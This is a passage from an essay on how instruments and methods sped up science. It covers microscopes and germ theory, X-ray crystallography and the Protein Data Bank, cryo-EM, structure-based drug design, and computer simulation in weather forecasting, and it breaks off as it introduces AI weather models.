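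Stronger lenses evidently did not guarantee more accurate observations. Giovanni Della Torre in Naples said that blood corpuscles were spheres, while in the 1770s the anatomist William Hewson said, correctly, that they were discs. *The Body through the Lens* (Foland, 2014) reports that both men used the same type of microscope and that Hewson used the weaker lenses. Lister later advised comparing two microscopes on the same specimen under the same light, and recommended the fine lines on butterfly and moth scales as a test.

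Other historians take positions between decline and continuity. *The invisible world* (Wilson, 1995) mainly covers the years 1620 to 1720 and argues that the microscope greatly changed how philosophers thought about nature. But according to Foland, Wilson holds that eighteenth-century physicians were at best ambivalent about the idea that living things spread disease. *The Microscope and the Eye* (Schickore, 2007) starts in 1740, and Foland credits it with showing that serious research continued, for example on nerve fibres. Schickore still places the dramatic growth in the microscope's uses in the early nineteenth century.

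Ratcliff's list is strong evidence that people were busy, but weaker evidence that they were learning quickly, for the same reason that counts of papers are a poor measure of discovery today. By his own account, naturalists avoided the smallest organisms for about twenty years. "Stagnation" describes the study of bacteria fairly well, though it is unfair to the people who studied polyps.

### From cells to germs

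Soon after better microscopes went on sale, botanists and anatomists had a general theory of cells. Schleiden argued in 1838 that plants are built from cells, and Schwann extended the idea to animals the following year. Lister's optics may deserve less of the credit than the dates suggest, because Robert Brown, who named the cell nucleus in the early 1830s, had made other important discoveries with strong single-lens microscopes, including Brownian motion, the random jiggling of small particles in water. Schleiden and Schwann also wrongly thought that new cells formed out of shapeless material. *The Schema and Organization of the Cell* recounts that botanists developed a theory of cell division from 1846, and that Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow applied it to animals between 1850 and 1855.

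By then the specimen was often a bigger problem than the lens. In the 1820s researchers teased apart or squashed fresh tissue until it was thin enough to let light through. Most tissue is nearly colourless, so even a sharp image showed little. From the 1850s anatomists used dyes such as carmine, which colours the nucleus more strongly than its surroundings. The new synthetic dye industry soon gave them many more. In the 1860s they learned to set tissue in wax and cut it into thin, even slices with a machine called a microtome. The word "chromosome", coined in 1888, means "coloured body" because chromosomes take up dye so well.

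Germ theory depended on these techniques and on a reason to think that microbes mattered. In the 1780s the Russian doctor Daniel Samoilowits reported animalcules in plague patients, though he wasn't sure that they caused the disease. To test whether Samoilowits could have seen plague bacteria, Foland looked at a related species through the same type of microscope and found that the bacteria were visible. Foland had modern samples and stains, so the test was probably easier than the original observation. Still, it suggests that some doctors had microscopes good enough to see bacteria about 90 years before Koch's work on anthrax. In Foland's view, they lacked a theory that would have made the sighting important. Samoilowits's report did little to change how doctors explained or treated disease.

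Something similar happened with anthrax. In 1850 the French physicians Pierre Rayer and Casimir Davaine saw tiny rods in the blood of sheep that had died of it, but attached little importance to them. Louis Pasteur then showed that particular microbes cause particular kinds of fermentation, and that a boiled broth stays sterile if dust from the air can't reach it. After reading Pasteur's work of 1861, Davaine returned to the rods, and in 1863 he argued that they caused the disease. He didn't need a better microscope to do this, because he had already seen the rods in 1850.

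Davaine's critics could reply that blood from a sick sheep contains many things besides rods. Koch, then a country doctor in Prussia, answered them in 1876. He grew the rods in fluid from the eyes of cattle and moved a trace of each culture into fresh fluid several times, until almost nothing of the original blood remained. Mice he infected with the last culture still died of anthrax.

Most diseases were harder to study because samples contained a mixture of microbes. In 1881 Koch described a way to grow bacteria on solid gelatin. On a solid surface a single bacterium stays where it lands and multiplies into a visible spot, so a researcher can pick out one kind and grow it alone. In 1882 he combined nearly all the new techniques to study tuberculosis. Its bacterium resists ordinary dyes, so he soaked his samples in an alkaline blue dye for about a day and then coloured everything else brown.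 He grew the bacterium on solidified blood serum, where colonies took roughly two weeks to appear, and used it to give guinea pigs the disease. By then he also had Abbe's improved lighting and oil-immersion lenses from Zeiss.

Some doctors acted on germ theory when it was plausible but not yet fully proven. Joseph Lister, the lens designer's son, read Pasteur and began treating surgical wounds with carbolic acid in 1865 to kill any microbes in them. This was eleven years before Koch's paper on anthrax.

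### The electron microscope

Abbe's formula implied that a much shorter wavelength would reveal much smaller details. Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built their first electron microscope in Berlin in 1931, and by 1933 Ruska had one that outperformed any light microscope. Electrons in such a microscope have a wavelength around 100,000 times shorter than that of green light, but resolution improved by far less. The magnetic coils that focus the electrons have severe spherical aberration, so designers had to restrict the beam to a narrow cone, much as lens makers had done before Lister.

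Siemens was selling electron microscopes by 1939, and researchers used them almost at once to photograph viruses. Cells were harder to photograph. Air scatters electrons, so the specimen has to sit in a vacuum, which dries it out. The specimen also has to be extremely thin, which Bath Medical Museum's *I hear of none that makes any other Use of that Instrument* describes as the main disadvantage of this type of microscope. Biologists needed slices of less than 0.1 micrometres, about fifty times thinner than those they cut for light microscopes, and wax was too soft to hold tissue for such thin cuts. The first published electron micrograph of a whole cell, in 1945, showed one that had grown flat on a surface and so needed no slicing. Between about 1949 and 1953 researchers developed hard plastics to hold the tissue, glass knives to cut it and better chemicals to preserve it. Biologists then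 quickly described the fine structure inside cells.

The electron microscope took about 20 years to become widely useful in cell biology, compared with more than 170 for the light microscope. As with the light microscope, specimen preparation lagged behind the instrument, and decades later cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen specimens, needed its own preparation methods. But biologists in the 1930s had advantages that Hooke and Leeuwenhoek mostly lacked. They already had cell theory and germ theory, and knew of viruses and cell parts that were too small to see clearly. They also had manufacturers, research institutes and journals that could spread a working technique within months.

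Neither delay had much to do with the price of microscopes. Leeuwenhoek could make hundreds of them at home, and cheaper ones would not have helped Samoilowits understand what his animalcules meant. Each time researchers solved one problem, progress depended on another, from the quality of lenses to the colour of specimens and the purity of cultures.

The light microscope is a poor guide to how long other instruments will take to transform a field. Historians write about it partly because its delay was unusually long, and very few people did research in 1700. We also can't tell from its history which missing piece mattered most, because better lenses, dyes, slicing machines and germ theory all arrived within about 50 years of each other. If Leeuwenhoek had taught his methods, doctors might have accepted germ theory generations earlier, or naturalists might only have described more animalcules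 that no doctor had reason to care about.

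## What did X-ray crystallography make faster?

Abbe's formula limits a light microscope to separating details at least about 0.2 micrometres apart, more than a thousand times the distance between neighbouring atoms in a molecule. X-rays have wavelengths of around 0.1 nanometres (billionths of a metre), short enough to show single atoms. No lens can gather scattered X-rays of this wavelength into an image, so crystallographers record how a crystal scatters the rays and calculate the image a lens would have formed.

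Crystallographers need a crystal because one molecule scatters far too few X-rays to measure. In a crystal, trillions of identical molecules sit in regular rows, and their scattering adds up to a measurable signal. To grow a protein crystal, a researcher purifies the protein, dissolves it, and slowly draws off water or adds salt until the molecules settle into an ordered pattern. Nobody can reliably predict which recipe will work, so laboratories often try hundreds, and some proteins never crystallise.

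### Spots without phases

Soon after Max von Laue's group discovered in 1912 that crystals diffract X-rays into a pattern of spots, Lawrence Bragg worked out where the spots come from. He treated a crystal as a stack of parallel layers of atoms, each reflecting a little of the beam. A ray that reflects from a deeper layer travels farther, and the reflections reinforce each other only if the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths. This gives Bragg's law:

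*nλ* = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* is a whole number. Suppose a salt crystal strongly reflects X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, which a copper source emits, at θ = 15.8°. The sine of 15.8° is 0.272, so with *n* = 1 the distance *d* is 0.154 / (2 × 0.272), or about 0.28 nanometres.

To find the atoms between and within the layers, crystallographers calculate the density of electrons at every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) by adding up one wave for each spot:

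density = (1/*V*) × sum of |*F*| cos[2π(*hx* + *ky* + *lz*) − α]

*V* is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and the whole numbers *h*, *k* and *l* label the spot. The height of the wave, |*F*|, is proportional to the square root of the spot's brightness. The detector does not record the phase α, which is how far the wave is shifted sideways. Crystallographers call this the phase problem.

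Adding two waves shows why phase matters. The sum cos(2π*x*) + cos(4π*x* − α) has one tall peak at *x* = 0 when the phase α is 0°. When α is 180°, the waves cancel there and form two lower peaks, one on either side. The spots are equally bright in both cases, so a crystallographer who guessed the phase wrong could see two atoms where there is one. *Introduction to phasing* (Taylor, 2010) describes a well-known demonstration in which combining the wave heights from a picture of a duck with the phases from a picture of a cat produces an image that looks like the cat.

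### From salt to haemoglobin

Solving the earliest structures didn't require phases. The symmetry of a salt crystal fixes the position of every atom, so Bragg could identify the right arrangement in 1913 by comparing candidates with the measured pattern. He had to find one unknown number for pyrite and one for calcite. *A history of experimental phasing in macromolecular crystallography* (Isaacs, 2016) says that such trial and error remained the normal method for decades. But every extra atom can add three unknown coordinates, so trial and error could not work for large molecules.

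| Molecule | Structure published | Atoms, not counting hydrogen | Approximate time from first attempt to structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | 1913 | 2 | Months |
| Penicillin | 1949 | 23 | 3 years (solved in 1945) |
| Vitamin B12 | 1957 | 93 | 8 years |
| Myoglobin | 1958 | 1,250 | 11 years |
| Haemoglobin | 1960 | 4,500 | 23 years |
| Insulin | 1969 | 400 | 34 years |

Dorothy Hodgkin led the work on penicillin, vitamin B12 and insulin. Penicillin and B12 contain a few atoms heavier than the rest, which helped her begin working out the phases. She did much of the rest through persistence and a feel for chemistry. Her penicillin structure settled an argument among chemists about how its atoms were joined. It came too late to affect the wartime supply, because manufacturers were already growing the mould in large tanks, which didn't require knowing the structure.

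DNA is missing from the table because Watson and Crick avoided the phase problem by building models from what chemists knew about the components and checking them against X-ray patterns from Rosalind Franklin and others. This took about a year and a half. Model building worked because DNA is a regular helix, whereas most proteins fold into irregular shapes that nobody could guess.

Dorothy Hodgkin (then Dorothy Crowfoot) and J. D. Bernal published the first good diffraction pattern from a protein crystal in 1934. It showed that proteins have definite structures, but nobody saw one of those structures for another 24 years. For the first 20 of those years, nobody knew how to get the phases of a protein. In 1954 Max Perutz, who had started work on haemoglobin in 1937, showed that he could get them by attaching mercury atoms to the same place on every molecule. A mercury atom has 80 electrons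 and a carbon atom has six, so adding mercury visibly changes the brightness of the spots. Taylor cites an estimate by Francis Crick and Beatrice Magdoff that one mercury atom in a protein of 1,000 atoms changes their brightness by 25% on average.

From these changes a crystallographer can locate the mercury and calculate the height and phase of its wave. Suppose that, for one spot, the protein alone gives a wave of height 10, the mercury one of height 4, and both together one of height 12. Waves of the same length add like arrows, so

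12² = 10² + 4² + 2 × 10 × 4 × cos φ

where φ is the difference in phase between the protein's wave and the mercury's. Then cos φ is 0.35, and φ is either 70° or −70°. A crystal with a heavy atom in a different place gives another pair of possible phases, and the true one appears in both pairs.

The heavy atom must leave everything else in place. Crick and Magdoff estimated that stretching a typical repeating unit by 0.5% changes the brightness by 15%, more than half the effect of the mercury. Insulin took 34 years although it is a small protein, partly because Hodgkin's group had trouble adding heavy atoms without disturbing the crystal.

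Progress was quick once the method existed. John Kendrew's group published the structure of myoglobin in 1958, four years after Perutz's demonstration. They used five heavy-atom versions of the crystal and worked out the phases by hand from diagrams, which Hendrickson (2023) notes in *Facing the phase problem* was laborious and error-prone. The image had a resolution of 0.6 nanometres, enough to follow the folded chain but not to see atoms.

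Sharper images depended on computers. Improving the resolution threefold, from 0.6 to 0.2 nanometres, takes 27 times as many spots and a map with 27 times as many points, because both numbers grow with the cube of the resolution. A program that simply adds every wave at every point therefore does about 730 times as much arithmetic.

### Why the numbers rose in the 1990s

Hendrickson recalls that crystallographers who met at Cold Spring Harbor in New York in 1971 thought their field had reached a productive maturity. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures, opened that year with seven structures. The table below uses figures from *PDB Statistics* by RCSB PDB, the archive's American partner.

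| Year | Structures released that year | Total in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 13 | 13 |
| 1980 | 16 | 69 |
| 1985 | 20 | 195 |
| 1990 | 142 | 507 |
| 1995 | 941 | 3,812 |
| 2000 | 2,624 | 13,583 |
| 2005 | 5,334 | 34,014 |
| 2010 | 7,742 | 69,486 |
| 2015 | 9,243 | 114,295 |
| 2020 | 14,006 | 172,815 |
| 2025 | 16,385 | 246,045 |

The Protein Data Bank grew about 27-fold in the 1990s, almost 80 years after the discovery of X-ray diffraction. *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank* (Burley, 2021) attributes this growth to several inventions that came together in that decade, most of which had little to do with diffraction itself.

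Crystallographers also needed a better supply of protein. Perutz had used horse blood and Kendrew sperm whale muscle, which contain plenty of the proteins they wanted, but most human proteins occur in tiny amounts. After gene cloning became routine, researchers could put a human gene into bacteria, which then made the protein in large amounts. The Protein Data Bank held only five structures of human proteins at the end of 1980, 39 at the end of 1990 and 2,644 at the end of 2000.

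Another was the synchrotron, a ring in which electrons circle at nearly the speed of light and give off intense X-rays. Physicists had developed these rings to study particles. The rings gave crystallographers stronger beams and a choice of wavelength, which led to a better way of finding phases. When the energy of the X-rays is close to the energy an element absorbs, atoms of that element shift the phase of the waves they scatter, an effect called anomalous scattering. Pairs of spots that would otherwise be equally bright then differ slightly, and the differences contain information about the phases.

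The Dutch crystallographer Johannes Bijvoet suggested using anomalous scattering alongside heavy atoms in 1954, but according to Isaacs, the instruments of the time could not record the small differences it produces. In 1981 Hendrickson and Martha Teeter solved a small protein called crambin using only the anomalous signal from its own sulphur atoms. Hendrickson then developed a method that uses several wavelengths on one crystal, so there is no need to match different crystals. His group also had bacteria build proteins with selenium in place of some of the sulphur, which provided a suitable atom for almost any protein. Researchers also learned to freeze their crystals, which slows X-ray damage about 50-fold. By 1991 the multi-wavelength method had produced only a few structures. From 2008 onwards, anomalous scattering provided the phases for about 90% of the structures solved without starting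 from a known one.

Most crystallographers now start from a known structure, using a method called molecular replacement. A program takes the structure of a similar protein from the archive, rotates and shifts it until it best fits the new diffraction data, and uses its phases. Taylor's rule of thumb is that the two proteins should share more than 25% of their amino acid sequence. Phases influence the image so strongly that the result can resemble the known protein too closely, so the crystallographer has to correct it against the new data.

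Michael Rossmann and David Blow laid the foundations of molecular replacement in 1962. The method uses a known structure to help solve a similar one, so each structure that researchers shared made later ones easier to solve. It was of little use until the archive held enough structures, but by 1991 it accounted for 51% of the new structures in a yearly survey by Hendrickson and a colleague.

Increased sharing also makes the growth look steeper than it was. Burley writes that journals and funders began requiring scientists to deposit their structures in this period. Annual releases rose from 192 in 1992 to 1,289 in 1994, and laboratories probably didn't become nearly seven times as productive in two years. But the rise continued long after any backlog would have cleared, so most of it must have come from scientists solving more structures.

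Even so, determining a single structure still takes months to years and may cost on the order of $100,000 or more, according to an estimate cited in Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). If a typical project now takes between six months and two years, it is roughly 10 to 50 times faster than Perutz's work on haemoglobin. This comparison overstates the speedup, because Perutz also had to invent the method.

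Knowledge has grown more slowly than the number of entries in the archive. Hill and Stein count only around 130,000 unique protein structures in it. Roughly 14,000 structures were released in 2020, of which 1,430 were the first for a particular human protein. Repeat structures are still useful, for instance for showing how a protein binds different drug candidates.

### Mass production

By the late 1990s biologists were reading genes much faster than crystallographers could solve the structures of the proteins those genes encode. Governments and charities responded with structural genomics, an attempt to produce structures on an industrial scale. The plan was to solve at least one member of each protein family by experiment and use those structures as templates for computer models of the rest. *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG*, a paper about one of the American centres, describes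 much early optimism that this approach could cover the whole range of protein sequences.

The US National Institutes of Health launched the Protein Structure Initiative in 2000. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) reports that nine pilot centres solved over 1,100 structures in five years. Most of the work then moved to four large production centres, and by the end of its third phase the programme had produced more than 9,400 structures. At $100,000 each, these would have cost nearly $1 billion. Programmes worldwide solved over 14,000. The centres standardised each step from gene to structure, but many proteins still failed at one of them.

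Japan's Protein 3000 project aimed for 3,000 structures in five years and delivered 3,199. *The evolution of structural genomics* reports that these covered 1,192 unique protein families, about twice as many as the American programme. The project was also the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and critics in the scientific press attacked how the money was distributed. The structures had little immediate impact, partly because many were of proteins with unknown functions.

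The American programme also changed course. Its third phase, PSI:Biology, gave more weight to each structure's immediate scientific value and had the centres work with biologists who were already studying particular proteins. This suggests that the critics had a point. The difficulty of solving structures had held up biologists who had a question about a protein, but for thousands of other proteins nobody yet had a question that a structure could answer.

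Supporters can reply that the benefits came later. By one estimate that Hendrickson cites, structural genomics supplied half of the new, non-duplicate sequence data in the archive between 2005 and mid-2007. He considers this variety crucial to the later success of AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein structures. Few of the programmes' funders could have counted on that in 2000. Michalska and Joachimiak, who both worked in structural genomics, also point to coronaviruses. Researchers solved about 20 structures of proteins from the first SARS virus between 2003 and 2007, and more than 1,200 from the virus that causes COVID-19 in a little over a year. Two structural genomics centres produced about 10% of the COVID-19 virus structures. Better methods clearly helped, but so did the many laboratories that dropped other work during the pandemic.

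### Doing without crystals

Faster X-ray methods didn't help with proteins that wouldn't crystallise, but cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) doesn't need a crystal. A researcher freezes a thin film of protein solution so quickly that the water turns to glass instead of ice crystals, then photographs the molecules with an electron microscope. Each picture is very faint because a strong beam would destroy the protein. Software works out which way each molecule was facing and combines hundreds of thousands of pictures into a three-dimensional image. Because magnetic lenses focus the electrons into an image, researchers don't have to recover lost phases.

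Richard Henderson and Nigel Unwin showed in 1975 that electron microscopes could reveal the structure of a protein, though they used flat crystals one molecule thick. Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026), in *Cryo-EM*, date the method's "resolution revolution" to the years after 2013. Much better electron detectors and image-processing software turned a technique for large, mostly symmetric complexes into one for many kinds of protein. Researchers released 67 cryo-EM structures in 2012 and 412 in 2016, according to RCSB PDB. X-ray crystallography also had a sound principle long before it had the several other inventions it needed.

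Cryo-EM has been most useful where crystals were hardest to grow. For natural complexes of membrane proteins, Subramaniam and colleagues report more than ten times as many structures from cryo-EM as from X-rays. Small proteins are still difficult because software can't easily determine their orientation. Those below 50 kilodaltons (about three times the weight of myoglobin) make up less than 2% of cryo-EM images in the public archive.

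X-ray crystallographers have deposited a steady total of about 10,000 structures a year since 2015. Almost all the growth since then has come from cryo-EM, which overtook X-rays in the first quarter of 2026 with 54.5% of new deposits, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). Without cryo-EM, the number of new structures each year would have levelled off a decade ago.

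### Did medicines arrive sooner?

Drug makers use structures to design small molecules that fit a drug target, which is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a medicine acts on. They first look for a pocket in the target where a small molecule could fit. Then, as Burley describes, they soak crystals of the target in small chemical fragments and use X-rays to see which ones bind. A typical collection has 500 to 5,000 fragments, and usually 1% to 5% of them bind. Chemists enlarge a promising fragment, solving new structures to check the fit as it grows. Burley conservatively estimates that companies keep about as many structures secret as the public archive holds.

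The best-known success involves HIV protease, an enzyme that the virus needs to cut its proteins to the right length. Researchers published its structure in 1989, and the first drug to block it won US approval in December 1995. Six years is very fast for a new kind of medicine. Structures helped chemists design several of these drugs, but chemists had a head start because companies had spent years trying to block renin, a related enzyme that affects blood pressure. Regulators also reviewed AIDS drugs unusually quickly.

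Finding a drug for KRAS, a protein that drives many cancers, took much longer. The archive has held a structure of it since 2000, but its surface seemed to have nowhere for a drug to bind. In 2013 chemists found a hidden pocket in one mutant form by testing molecules that attach permanently to the mutated spot. The first drug to use this pocket, sotorasib, was approved in 2021.

Burley, Wu-Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of structural biology and the protein data bank*, summarise an earlier analysis of 210 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2010 and 2016. It concluded that structures in the Protein Data Bank had helped with 88% of them. Burley and colleagues then studied 34 cancer drugs approved between 2019 and 2023. The data bank held a structure of the target for all 34, and the median gap between the first such structure and the drug's approval was more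 than 17 years. They judged that companies had definitely used structures to improve half of the drugs, and had probably done so for about another 30%.

Several of the researchers behind these counts work for the archive, and they concede they can't be certain that project teams used its data. Their claim that the data helped with all 34 drugs is too strong. The first structure of the target of relugolix, a prostate cancer drug, appeared in 2020, the year the drug was approved, so its makers must have designed and tested it without that structure.

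The 88% figure also doesn't show how many drugs would have failed or come later without structures. Crystallographers and drug makers tend to work on the same medically important proteins, so most targets of approved drugs would probably be in the archive even if structures were useless for design. A better test would compare similar targets whose structures became available at different times. The figure of about half of the cancer drugs is more informative because it rests on more direct evidence, but it doesn't measure how much time the structures saved.

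Structures mainly speed up the search for a molecule that binds well to a chosen protein. They help much less in showing whether blocking that protein will make patients better. Burley cites an analysis in which lack of benefit accounted for up to 66% of failures in Phase II trials, the stage at which companies usually first test whether a drug works.

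## What has computer simulation made faster?

A simulation uses known equations to calculate how a system behaves when nobody can solve the equations directly and an experiment would be impractical. An engineer can't solve the equations for air flowing around a whole aircraft by hand, and a meteorologist can't try out next week's weather in a laboratory, but both can divide the problem into many small pieces and have a computer work through them. A simulation starts from a description of a system and produces numbers that nobody has measured yet, whereas crystallographers used computers to turn measurements into images.

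### Random numbers and moving atoms

Two of the main methods came from American nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1946, while recovering from an illness, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wondered how often a game of solitaire can be won. There were too many possible orders of the cards to work through, but he could play a hundred games and count the wins. He and John von Neumann applied the idea to neutrons, whose paths through a material depend on a long series of chance collisions. Their colleagues ran the first such calculations on an electronic computer in 1948 and named the method Monte Carlo, after the casino.

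Monte Carlo sampling, for example, can estimate π from darts thrown at random at a square board with a circle that just touches its sides. The circle covers π/4 of the square, so four times the share of darts that land inside it is an estimate of π. The typical error is about 0.16 with 100 darts and about 0.016 with 10,000, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many darts.

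Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move over time. The program calculates the force on each atom from the positions of the others, moves every atom for a tiny interval, and repeats. Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright introduced the method in the 1950s with hard spheres that bounced off each other. In 1957 they reported that such spheres form a crystal at high density, even though nothing attracts them to each other. Physicists had disagreed about this, and experiments couldn't settle it because no real atom is a perfectly hard sphere. Laboratory evidence from tiny plastic beads in liquid came almost thirty years later.

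Real molecules are much harder to simulate. Their chemical bonds vibrate so fast that each step of the simulation can cover only about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one microsecond takes about a billion steps.

### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting has the best records of what simulation achieved. Early in the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to calculate future weather from the current state of the atmosphere. Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand during the First World War. His six-hour forecast predicted a larger change in air pressure than any storm produces, on a day when the pressure hardly changed. His equations were mostly sound, but the winds and pressures he started from were slightly inconsistent with each other.

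Researchers in Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, for days that had already passed, and a group in Stockholm made the first in real time in 1954. Computers could not handle the full set of equations until the 1970s, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). The idea therefore took about 70 years to come into full use, and most of that time was spent waiting for another instrument, the computer.

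Forecasters divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and give each cell a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. A computer uses the values in neighbouring cells to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation with the new values. It uses approximate rules for clouds and turbulence smaller than a cell. In 2015 the finest global model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had two million columns of cells 16 km apart. It forecast ten days in 1,440 ten-minute steps.

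Halving the distance between cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The time step usually has to be halved too, because the calculation can become unstable if a disturbance crosses more than about one cell per step. With twice as many steps, the simulation takes 16 times as much computing. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the horizontal spacing in ECMWF's weather model fell from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. If the height of the cells and the time step had shrunk in proportion, this would have taken about 300,000 times as much computing.

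Every cell also needs a starting value, but weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites observe only some places at some times. Forecasters fill the gaps with data assimilation, which combines new observations with a forecast from a few hours earlier. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 10 °C for a cell, with a typical error of 1 °C, and a station there reports 12 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 °C. If the two errors are independent, each value gets a weight of one over its squared error, here 1 and 4. The best estimate is the weighted average, (1 × 10 + 4 × 12) / 5 = 11.6 °C.

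In 1997 ECMWF began using a method that does this for the whole atmosphere at once. The program searches for the starting state from which the model best reproduces all the observations made over several hours. The method took more than ten years to develop.

Forecasts for the southern hemisphere show how much the starting data mattered. The south has far fewer weather stations, and its forecasts used to be clearly worse than the north's, even though the same model on the same computer produced both. After 1999 the gap nearly closed, which Bauer and colleagues credit to better use of satellite data. Faster computers alone can't explain this, because they would have helped both hemispheres, but using the satellite data better did take a lot of computing.

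Bauer and colleagues also describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. When researchers reran it while keeping the tropical eastern Pacific close to the best estimate of actual conditions there, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. That part of the Pacific had few wind measurements, and this shortage had probably spoiled the European forecast.

Weather forecasts gained about one day of useful range per decade. In 2015 a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. The pace has held up fairly well since. According to ThatsMaths' *Joining Forces to Improve Weather Forecasts* (2024), seven-day forecasts now match the five-day forecasts of 2000 and the three-day forecasts of 1980, a gain of four days in 44 years. Mass (2026), in *How Far into the Future Do Weather Prediction Models Have Skill?*, puts the useful range of the main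 American model at about eight days and recalls that thirty years ago people would have smirked at a forecast beyond four or five days.

Weather forecasts don't improve steadily from year to year. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, saw no clear recent improvement in one score that ECMWF has tracked since 1981. But ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports the largest improvement in more than a decade on a measure that filters out some of the natural variation in how predictable the weather is. That improvement followed an upgrade to the physics model in late 2024.

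The gain of a day per decade in forecasts improves something people use, though it may sound slow next to the 27-fold growth of the Protein Data Bank in the 1990s. A forecast reaches farmers and airlines within hours, without first needing anything like the barnacle laboratory's five-year harbour trial.

### A hundred times the computing for one more day

Bauer and colleagues estimate that computing power grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, or a hundredfold per decade. Each extra day of forecast took about a decade to gain, so it came with roughly a hundred times as much computing, as well as better satellites and science.

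The atmosphere is chaotic, which helps explain why large increases in computing power extend weather forecasts only slightly. Small errors in the starting state grow exponentially until they overwhelm the forecast. If errors double every two days, each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days. Halving the spacing of the model's grid, meanwhile, takes 16 times as much computing.

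Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in five fields. For each, they collected records of performance and the computing power used to achieve it, then fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the performance gain associated with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing | Share of variation explained | Data points |
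|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

In chess, a player rated 242 points above an opponent wins about 80% of the available points. Chess is also where it is easiest to see why each further gain takes many times more computing. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. In weather forecasting, the average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing,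 that improvement takes about 300 million times as much computing.

The fitted slopes are more believable than the shares of improvement credited to computing. Computing power rose steadily for decades, but so did the number of satellites and the quality of data assimilation, so a line fitted to computing power also picks up their effects. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers routinely test whether extra computing improves their results, and that the owners of these systems would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it if it didn't. That is good evidence that computing helped, but it doesn't show that computing was responsible for up to 94% of the improvement in forecasts.

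Two of the five results are weak even as correlations. The protein result is based on only five programs, which differed in design as well as computing power, and two of them were versions of AlphaFold. The oil result is based only on BP, because the records of three other companies were too sparse or too erratic. It also relies on an estimate that, with fixed computing power, the success rate in finding oil would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the estimates imply that this growth added about 228 percentage points to the success rate while the shortage of easy wells took away nearly 300, so they can't describe the whole period.

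Still, the broad pattern fits what weather forecasters and chess programmers know about their own fields. Exponential growth in computing power produced steady, roughly linear progress, and that growth was affordable mainly because chips kept getting cheaper. Forecasters have long wanted a global model with cells 1 km across. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would need 2,000 times as much computing power.

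### Where simulation replaced experiments

Aircraft designers used simulation to cut down on physical tests. Boeing says it tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Computer simulations had ruled out most of the bad designs before anyone built a model. Boeing still needed wind tunnels and flight tests, partly because airflow close to a stall is very hard to calculate.

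Drug designers had similar hopes. In 1981, *Fortune* magazine presented designing drugs by computer as the next industrial revolution. Drug companies adopted the programs but kept making and testing compounds in large numbers, and in the 1990s many bought robots to test hundreds of thousands at a time.

Early programs were bad at predicting how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein. Binding strength depends on a small difference between large energies, because the molecule loses contacts with water as it gains contacts with the protein. At body temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, less than the energy of a typical hydrogen bond, changes the predicted strength tenfold. Proteins also move as they bind. The first simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered about nine picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but some important movements take microseconds or longer.

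Aircraft designers knew the equations for moving air and could check a prediction in a wind tunnel within weeks. Drug designers knew the equations for electrons, but no computer could solve them for a whole protein in water, so they used rough approximations. They had no equations for how a molecule would affect a patient, and finding out took years.

Weather forecasters know most of their equations and check their forecasts against the actual weather every day. Bauer and colleagues regard this worldwide checking as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because it lets forecasters test whether a change to the model helps. Climate modellers use much the same equations but must wait decades to check a projection for 2100. These cases suggest that simulation speeds up a field most when researchers know the equations and can check predictions quickly. They don't show which condition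 matters more, since weather and aerodynamics meet both and drug design met neither.

### Forecasting without the equations

AI weather models help separate the two conditions, because most of them don't contain the equations of motion. During training, a model receives the recorded state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state six hours later, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this over decades of weather records. To forecast ten days ahead, it takes 40 steps, using each prediction as input for the next, while ECMWF's 2015 model took 1,440 steps.

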